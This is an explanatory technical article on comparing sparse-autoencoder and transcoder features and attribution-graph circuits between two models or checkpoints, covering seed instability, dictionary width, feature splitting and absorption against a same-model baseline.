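# The feature correspondence problem: comparing circuits between two models or checkpoints

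## What it means to say that a feature changed between two models

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, step by step. Researchers describe the computation behind a behaviour as a circuit, a small network of parts with describable functions that carries signals from the input to the output. Further training often changes what a model does, and one natural way to explain the change is to draw the circuit before and after and look for the parts that differ. The feature correspondence problem is the difficulty of knowing which part of one circuit corresponds to which part of the other.

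Suppose a base language model continues the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a". A fine-tuned copy, the same model after further training on narrower material, continues with "an", the right article if the next word is "accountant". A researcher draws both circuits, finds a part for "accountant" only in the second, and reports that fine-tuning created an accountant feature. The two models are invented, but the prompt is real. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave prompts like it to Qwen-3, a family of open models. The smallest models always produced "a", and the 14-billion-parameter model got most of the "an" cases right.

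### Latents and features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector, which is updated as it moves through the layers, is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once with an attention step that brings in information from other tokens and once with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token's vector separately. The vector at a given place in the model is the activation there. Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because most respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

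Researchers therefore rewrite the activation in a much larger vocabulary of directions, only a few of which are in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that does this. It reads an activation $a(x)$ and approximates it as

$$\hat a(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\,d_j + b,$$

where $d_j$ is a learned direction, $h_j(x)$ is the strength with which the SAE uses it on input $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards a close approximation and keeps nearly all the $h_j$ at zero on any one token. The public SAEs that Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied on Pythia-70M, a small open model, have 32,768 directions and use 16 of them per token.

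A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It reads the input $u$ of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output:

$$z = f(W_{enc}u + b_{enc}), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{MLP}}(u) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $f$ is a function that sets weak signals to zero, and $z$ is again mostly zeros. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains that an SAE learns to approximate its input $x$, while a transcoder learns to approximate $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$. So an SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, while a transcoder provides an approximate replacement for a step of the calculation. Each unit of a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. It isn't settled which kind of dictionary gives the better approximation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites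 experiments on GPT-2-small and two Pythia models in which transcoders matched or beat SAEs, and others on Gemma 2 2B in which they did strictly worse across six layers.

A dictionary is the full set of units learned for one place. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for one learned unit, the pair of an activation $h_j$ and a direction $d_j$, and "feature" for a property of the model that such a unit may capture. Many papers call the units features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do so deliberately in *Circuit Tracing* because they think the word better conveys the computational role of a transcoder's units.

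The looser usage does little harm with a single model, but with two it obscures whether the models differ or only their dictionaries do, because a latent belongs to a dictionary and each dictionary is trained separately. The base model in the example might well represent "accountant" even though its dictionary has no latent for it. A dictionary might also spread one feature over several narrower latents, which is known as feature splitting.

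### From latents to a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph is a circuit made of latents, built for one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first create a replacement model by swapping every MLP for its transcoder reconstruction. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, and the resulting replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's for about half of the test prompts.

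That copy is too inexact to explain a single answer, so they adjust it for the specific prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at every token and layer. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on every other token) and the denominators of the normalisation steps at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. In this model, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

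The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which hold the added-back corrections. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

When the source is a latent, $a_s$ is its activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation changes the target's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Suppose the copy's "accountant" latent has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a latent that promotes the word "an". The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the second latent fires if it has a threshold of 1.5 and no other input.

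Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and they have no readable meaning. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that in circuits built from SAEs, removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model. The readable part of such a circuit therefore depends on the error nodes.

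A node may matter through long chains of edges as well as direct ones. To rank nodes by their total influence on the output, one takes the absolute value of every edge, scales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and collects them in a matrix $N$. The sum over paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I,$$

and a node's influence is its entry in the output rows of $B$, averaged with the output tokens' probabilities as weights. Pruning then keeps only the most influential nodes. At the default setting it cuts their number about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

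All of this describes the local replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model by a different mechanism. Intervening on latents in the original model tests for this. In such tests, the graph's influence scores between pairs of latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier latent on the later one. This supports using a graph as a source of hypotheses reasonably well, though the two models' responses matched much less closely many layers downstream.

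The graph has a different kind of gap because it takes the attention patterns as given. If fine-tuning changed which tokens the model attends to, the weights $w$ will differ, but the graph will not show why.

### Four readings of "changed"

Someone who reports that the accountant feature changed could mean any of these:

1. The feature exists in only one model. Nothing in the base model stands for "accountant", and something in the copy does.
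2. The feature writes a different direction. Both models have it, but later layers receive a different signal from it in the copy.
3. The feature is active on different inputs. In the base model it responds to the word "accountant" itself, and in the copy also to a description of the job, which is why it now fires on this prompt.
4. The feature's edges and influence differ. It fires on the same texts and writes the same direction in both models, but only in the copy does it feed the latent that promotes "an".

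Evidence that a feature changed in one sense need not show that it changed in another. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for direction and activity. Even when two dictionaries both reconstruct perfectly, two latents can write the same direction but never fire on the same input, or fire in exact proportion but write perpendicular directions.

In practice, existing features seem to take on new roles. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports support for the view that fine-tuning for reasoning teaches a model to backtrack (to write "Wait" and reconsider) using representations the base model already had. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed circuits for mathematical tasks across checkpoints (saved stages of training). It counted the nodes and edges that changed, relative to the size of the initial circuit, and found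 that edges changed more. Such a count is meaningful only if nodes can be matched from one checkpoint to the next, which is uncertain when the nodes are latents.

An edge can also change either because the activation feeding it changed or because the connection itself changed. If the edge in the example was 1 in the base model and is 2 in the copy, the activation may have gone from 2 to 4, or the weight from 0.25 to 0.5. The size of the activation depends on a convention, since doubling $d_j$ and halving $h_j$ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Strengths can therefore be compared only when every direction has the same length.

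Existence in only one model is the hardest of the four to establish, because a node can be missing from a graph for reasons that have little to do with the model. Pruning may have removed it, the dictionary may never have learned a latent for it (leaving its contribution in an error node), or the latent may have fallen just under the threshold for being active. Li shows that this last case happens easily in SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents per token, where switching off a single latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. On a counting task, Hanna and Ameisen found latents for the number 1, and to a lesser extent 2 and 3, more often than for higher numbers. They leave open whether the models lack the others or the transcoders missed them.

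### What the difference between two graphs contains

Suppose the researcher trained one dictionary on the base model and another, separately, on the copy. Li writes the weights between the latents of one layer and the next as a product, $W = EJD$. The columns of $D$ are the directions that the earlier latents write, the rows of $E$ are the directions that the later latents read, and $J$ gives the model's own response at the later layer to a small change at the earlier one. Only $J$ comes straight from the model. With 0 for the base model and 1 for the copy, a little algebra gives

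$$W_1 - W_0 = E_1(J_1 - J_0)D_1 + (E_1J_0D_1 - E_0J_0D_0).$$

The first term is the change in the model's response, expressed in the copy's dictionary. The second is the difference between two dictionaries' descriptions of the same response, and it can be large even when $J_1 = J_0$. Some of this difference may be real, since fine-tuning can shift the activations and a new dictionary will change with them. Some may come only from a different random start, and the subtraction can't separate the two. The subtraction also assumes that row 5 of one matrix and row 5 of the other belong to the same latent, so it presupposes a solution to the correspondence problem.

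The dictionary can account for a large share of the apparent change. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds on an unchanged Pythia-70M and paired their latents one to one. The pairing scored only 0.22 at reproducing the graph, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an empty graph. The exact figure may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from one small model and a graph that spans a single layer.

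The type of dictionary also affects the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed the same prompt with each type, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph folded into the first layer. Anyone who used per-layer transcoders for the base model and a cross-layer one for the copy could conclude that fine-tuning had shortened the computation.

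### Three kinds of model pair

How much a researcher can compare depends on how the two models are related. The easiest case is a model and its fine-tuned copy, or two nearby checkpoints of one training run. The copy started from the base model's weights, so a direction in one residual stream usually means something similar in the other, at least if the fine-tuning is light. The researcher can then measure all four readings, including the cosine between the directions that two latents write. They can also carry the base model's dictionary over to the copy, or train a single dictionary on both models (a crosscoder), instead of training two unrelated ones.

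In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual model on Arabic, Chinese or German, then continued training the base model's transcoder on each fine-tuned model's activations. They labelled a latent "high-change" if the cosine between its old and new directions fell below 0.5. These latents clustered in the late layers. But directions can also drift simply because the transcoder was trained for longer, so the number of high-change latents needs to be compared with the number found after continuing to train the transcoder for equally long on the unchanged base model.

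Two models of one architecture that were trained independently are harder to compare. If every vector in a residual stream is rotated and the weights that read and write it are adjusted to match, the outputs stay the same (normalisation complicates this a little), so there is no reason to expect two training runs to produce the same axes. The cosine between the two "accountant" directions is therefore meaningless until someone has fitted a map from one space to the other. Activity on the same texts and effects on the output can still be compared if both models share a tokeniser. Summaries by layer can also be compared. Harrasse and colleagues trained 12-layer models on data with between 20% and 90% English and scored each latent by how evenly its activity spread over five languages. The middle layers scored highest in every mixture. This comparison did not require matching latents between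 models, so it does not show how any particular feature differs between them.

When two models have different architectures, or are different sizes within one family, their feature vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions, so the cosine between them is undefined. Their layer numbers also no longer correspond. Activity can still be compared wherever the tokens match, and so can influence, because it is scaled to be a share of a total.

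Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models in this way. In each model, they selected the latents that were active on the prompt's last token and either promoted the planned word, such as "accountant", or had it in at least five of their ten most activating texts. They then measured the share of influence that passed through this group. On "an" prompts, the share tended to be larger when the model answered correctly, and setting the group to zero hurt performance. Because the rule selects latents by their role, the small model's accountant latent doesn't have to match the large model's. However, the size of the group still depends on what each transcoder learned, so a model with a poorer transcoder could appear to plan less.

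## How far two dictionaries of the same model already disagree

Two separately trained dictionaries differ partly because they start from different random numbers. To measure this effect, one can train a second dictionary on the unchanged base model and count how many of the first dictionary's latents reappear. The disagreement between these two dictionaries is the same-model baseline. If 70% of latents fail to reappear when the model is unchanged, then finding 70% missing from the fine-tuned copy's dictionary is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything.

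### How many latents come back

The best-known measurement comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; first released in January 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. All the SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

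The latents of a dictionary come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents passed. For dictionaries with 131K latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

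These numbers depend somewhat on the threshold. The similarities fall into two clusters, one of closely matched pairs and one of pairs with little similarity, but latents that were matched to the same partner both times had an average cosine of only 0.72, so a stricter threshold would exclude many of them.

Some latents without a counterpart in the other seed are still interpretable. One seed produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when the latent fired with a score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other seed fired on stray characters inside words, often in non-English text, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. If the first dictionary had come from a fine-tuned model and the second from its base model, a researcher could easily have reported that fine-tuning taught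 the model to recognise legal citations.

The share of latents that appear in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. With nine SAEs, it was still about 35%, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

### Which latents come back

A share for the whole dictionary gives no information about any one latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore estimated a probability for each. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They took one SAE as the anchor and checked each of its latents against the other $N = 95$:

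$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the direction that latent $i$ of the anchor writes, and the indicator is 1 if some latent of SAE $k$ writes a similar direction. The latent's stability $\hat p_i$ is the estimated chance that it reappears in a fresh training run.

On average, a latent came back in about 75% of runs, but few latents were near that average. Roughly half came back in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The average is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Part of the gap may come from the looser test, which ignores the encoder, and part from the different model, layer and dictionary size. Imposing the one-to-one rule on the GPT-2 dictionaries left the set of matched latents almost unchanged, so the rule doesn't explain the gap.

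Unstable latents (those in the bottom tenth or so) fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond to how a word is spelled. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively.

To test whether unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of either unstable or stable latents and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its error in predicting the next token. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did little harm, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more.

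This result is less reassuring about circuits than about ordinary text, because the test averages over random groups of latents and all kinds of tokens, whereas an attribution graph explains one prompt. A latent for "accountant" that fires on one token in ten thousand would barely affect the average but could still determine whether the model writes "a" or "an".

In a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2, which has learned nothing, the share of latents that reappeared under a new seed collapsed, even though many latents still got descriptions that scored well. This supports treating stability across seeds as a sign of real structure, so a latent's stability is stronger evidence than a convincing description.

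### Width, layer and sparsity method

Both studies found that agreement depends heavily on the dictionary's settings. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, agreement fell as the dictionary got wider and as k increased, and rose with longer training. Agreement was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even sharper dependence on k. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and about 56% at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256.

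The effect of width is less regular than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% to 8.8% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Instability mostly fell with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, but it didn't in every Pythia setting.

Studies disagree about how the sparsity method affects reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less reproducible than ReLU SAEs, an older type that keeps activations sparse with an L1 penalty (proportional to their total size). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable with the right choices, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Their score is an average similarity between paired latents, so it can't be compared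 directly with a share of latents above a threshold. But they also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, which does conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding. Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead latents, which never fire, may explain part of the conflict.

Counting dead latents can affect the comparison, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) filters out latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less before comparing seeds.

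On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the older ReLU type was more stable than TopK but explained less of the variance in the activations. With about 62 active latents per token, a ReLU SAE had 0.3% unstable latents and explained 83.3% of the variance. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents had 9.8% unstable latents and explained 89.2%. I doubt this ranking holds for every model. On CLIP, a model that processes images, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found an average decoder cosine of only 0.525 between the matched latents of ReLU SAEs.

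### Transcoders

Width has a larger effect on transcoders, which circuit work mostly uses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with k = 64 and only the seed differing within a pair. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities to some latent in the other run were both above 0.7.

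| Latents in the transcoder | Shared with the other seed | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations | Shared latents that track one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9.8k | about 30% | 29.6% | 7.6k |
| 65k | 13.0k | about 20% | 24.9% | 9.6k |
| 128k | 16.5k | about 13% | 21.6% | 11.1k |
| 256k | 20.4k | about 8% | 20.4% | 12.6k |
| 1M | 22.0k | about 2% | 13.7% | 10.5k |

Making the transcoder 32 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of shared latents. At most widths, the majority of the shared latents read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as a single MLP neuron. At a width of one million, about 98% of latents had no counterpart in the other run, and these unmatched latents accounted for about 86% of all activations. A graph built from such a transcoder would therefore consist mostly of nodes that a second run would not reproduce.

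Too little training may explain much of this disagreement. With k fixed at 64, the average latent fires on about one token in 500 in the narrowest transcoder and one in 16,000 in the widest, so latents in the widest have far fewer examples to learn from. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared trained latents with their random starting points in transcoders with 262k latents. For latents that did not track a neuron, the median cosine similarity between the trained and initial encoder directions was 0.48. Latents that have barely moved during training will differ between two runs with different starting points.

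The figures cover one layer of one model and one sparsity method. In a JumpReLU transcoder, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, most latents that fired at all had moved well away from their starting points. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that many latents in JumpReLU transcoders recur across seeds without tracking a neuron.

### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

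Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs the activations, but reconstruction can stop improving long before the latents are reproducible across seeds. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), measured both in a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when dictionaries from different seeds were no more similar to one another than random dictionaries. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73.

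Liu's measure takes each latent's highest decoder cosine with any latent in the other dictionary, then averages these over all latents. Even random directions score above zero, because the best of many random candidates will be fairly close. For $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best cosine is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$. Liu's figure of 0.73 was 2.44 times the random level, so the random level was about 0.30 in the model's 128 dimensions. For 32,768 latents in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the formula gives about 0.16, so few matches above 0.7 there can be due to chance.

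On one layer of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training. This suggests that some of the disagreement attributed to width comes from unfinished training. But longer training does not remove all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

When two models are compared, their dictionaries must have the same training budget. If the base model's dictionary trained ten times as long as the fine-tuned copy's, the two could reconstruct activations equally well and still differ for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

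### Why the seeds disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss being non-convex, meaning that it has many separate low points. Training moves downhill from a random start and stops in one of them. Another set of latents might reconstruct just as well, but training would have to pass through worse dictionaries to reach it. Paulo and Belrose add that TopK may make this worse, since a tiny change in a weight can switch a latent on or off.

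Gerasimov and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which several sets of directions describe the same region equally well. For example, three latents that write directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane can reconstruct any point in it exactly with two active latents, because every point lies between two of the directions. Three latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do the same. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.5, so no latents match under the 0.7 rule.

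To test whether this could produce the pattern they saw, they built artificial data with known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time. The latents for the other twenty had a stability of only about 0.25, although they covered a similar region with each seed.

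In GPT-2, the directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one seed also summarised those of other seeds nearly as well. The region these latents occupy has an effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to those the latents hardly use, of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. That is about 450 to 500 dimensions, so knowing that an unstable latent lies in this region narrows down its direction only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not account for every unstable latent.

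If it does account for many, the base model's dictionary may lack an "accountant" latent simply because it divides the same region along different directions.

### Remedies

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes restricting each decoder direction to a weighted average of data points, typically the centres of clusters of activations, and argues that this gives a loose form of stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the apparent benefit came from starting every run with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, which made the dictionaries identical before training.

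Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the archetypal restriction from that of a shared starting point on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, measuring distance as one minus the average cosine of matched latents. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended 0.200 apart and archetypal SAEs 0.170. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared cluster centres, without the archetypal restriction, ended only 0.112 apart. When archetypal SAEs were given different starts, they converged more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens they were about 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs, on a slightly different distance measure. The restriction also hurt reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung did not search over settings, so the restriction may still help under other settings.

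Starting the base model's dictionary and the copy's from one seed creates the same problem. Agreement will rise, but some of it will come from latents that stayed close to their shared starting point and would match whatever the two models computed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers. A shared seed can still be useful if one checks how far the matched latents moved during training.

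Consistency training addresses a different problem, despite its name. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, try to stop one dictionary from using different latents for the same feature on different inputs. For each latent $i$ they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and add a penalty proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine (zero if negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over a batch of inputs. Splitting a feature between two similar latents makes the sum of the norms larger than keeping it in one, so training favours a single latent. On Gemma 2 2B this reduced feature splitting and feature absorption, in which a general latent falls silent where a more specific one has taken over, without harming reconstruction.

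Jin and colleagues got similar scores across five training seeds, but two dictionaries can have equally little absorption and still contain different latents. Eliminating absorption also may not eliminate seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with longer training, while agreement between seeds gets better.

Pooling latents over seeds addresses the problem most directly. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most stable and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Some of the selected latents became less stable during training, which suggests that the less stable directions contribute to reconstruction.

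Pooling requires several training runs for each model, and it favours latents that fire often. If fine-tuning mainly altered a rare feature, the selection could discard the latent a researcher wants to find. The base model and the copy also still have separate dictionaries, which researchers must match.

### Reading a comparison against the baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher trains dictionaries of 100,000 latents on a base model and its fine-tuned copy, and that the two dictionaries share 27% of their latents. That leaves 73,000 latents in each without a partner. If two dictionaries of the base model share only 30%, then 70,000 latents would have lacked a partner even without fine-tuning. The excess is 3,000, or about 4% of the unmatched latents, so attributing a given unmatched latent to fine-tuning would usually be a mistake.

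Suppose a dictionary of the base model and a dictionary of the copy share 27% of their features. If several pairs of base-model dictionaries share anywhere from 26% to 34%, then 27% is within the normal spread. The comparison also needs a baseline for the copy. If two dictionaries of the copy also share only 27%, the copy may simply have dictionaries that are harder to reproduce.

The baseline also has to include every difference in dictionary training that the comparison includes. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights but kept the text and its order fixed. Training the copy's dictionary on different text, or on the same text in a different order, adds further sources of disagreement that the baseline needs to include. A published figure such as 30% can't replace this baseline, because the share changes so much with width, k and training time.

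The overall share can also stay close to the baseline when the model has changed. Fifty altered latents out of 100,000 would move it by 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice, yet those fifty might explain the whole change in behaviour.

One way to assess a claim about a single latent is to compare its stability in the copy with the chance of finding it in a new dictionary of the base model. Suppose the copy's "accountant" latent has a stability of 0.3. Even if the base model were no different, a single base dictionary would lack the latent 70% of the time, so its absence is very weak evidence that the models differ. With a stability of 0.95, the figure falls to 5%, but many latents could still be missing by chance. If 50,000 latents had that stability, about 2,500 would be missing from any one base dictionary. About 125 would be missing from both of two base dictionaries, about six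 from all of three, and on average fewer than one from all of four.

A researcher who searches the whole dictionary for new latents needs around four dictionaries of the base model, and enough dictionaries of the copy to estimate stability. A single training run may be enough for a first screen. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from one run to predict which latents were stable, and scored 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to discard weak candidates before doing more runs, but too error-prone to settle a claim about one latent.

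## How dictionary size decides which features exist

Dictionaries trained on the same model also disagree when they have different widths. A wider dictionary has latents for things the narrower one missed, but it also splits what the narrower one already covered into finer latents. A latent can therefore be missing from one dictionary because that dictionary describes the same activations in finer or coarser units.

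### Why latents split

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first reported feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of increasing width on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, though the researchers saw no pattern in it at first. Together, the three seemed to cover everything the original latent had fired on.

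Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would return, and that smaller dictionaries roughly summarize this set with less specific features. Their own results were more complicated, since latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next.

The training objective encourages both because it penalises latent activity but not the number of latents in the dictionary. Splitting the base64 latent into three leaves about one of them active on each base64 token. The three narrower directions can fit their tokens more closely, so reconstruction improves with little loss of sparsity.

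Merging two latents into one can lower the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so "blue square" activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the separate latents and √2, about 1.41, for the combined one, and the reconstruction is identical. In a TopK SAE, the combined latent takes up one of the k places instead of two. The wider dictionary scores better even though the network represents colour and shape separately, so a narrow latent need not correspond to anything the model treats as a unit.

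### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested what a wider dictionary adds by inserting its latents into a narrower one, a method they call stitching. If a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If it increases the error, it duplicates information already in the narrower dictionary, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Reconstruction latents can only replace existing latents.

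"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The comparison involves adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. Testing every combination would take too long, so the latents were sorted by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower SAE. Adding those below 0.7 tended to reduce the narrower SAE's reconstruction error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) fell below 0.7 when compared with the smallest, and adding them all reduced the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, and that SAE reconstructed the inputs on which this latent fired unusually badly.

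The paper also compares SAEs of the same size trained on the same model. Between these, 94% of latents passed the 0.7 test, which is looser than Paulo and Belrose's. On these SAEs, retraining therefore left about 6% of latents without a counterpart, while doubling the width left 43%, about seven times as many. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that best separated novel latents from redundant ones was 0.4, so a cosine threshold chosen on one model may be wrong for another.

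Reconstruction latents often have to be swapped in groups. Leask and colleagues linked any two latents whose cosine similarity passed the threshold, then swapped each connected group together. These swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents per token. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, but in others a latent in the wider SAE resembled several latents in the narrower one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble latents for "blue" and "square".

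If wide dictionaries contain such combinations, we should be able to decompose them. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. It represented each direction with about 4 of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

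The decomposition is partial because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% could be noise from training, or something specific to Einstein that the pieces don't capture. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that widening a dictionary leads to one complete list of indivisible features.

### When a general latent falls silent

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general latent survives and appears to mean what it did before. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traces it to features that form a hierarchy, where the specific feature never occurs without the general one. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so representing the two features separately takes two latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". The dictionary can instead add the "starts with S" direction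 to the "short" latent and switch the general latent off for that word, which keeps reconstruction perfect with one fewer active latent.

They reproduced this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one), the general feature's latent stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent added the sum of both features' directions to the reconstruction. The other two features were unaffected.

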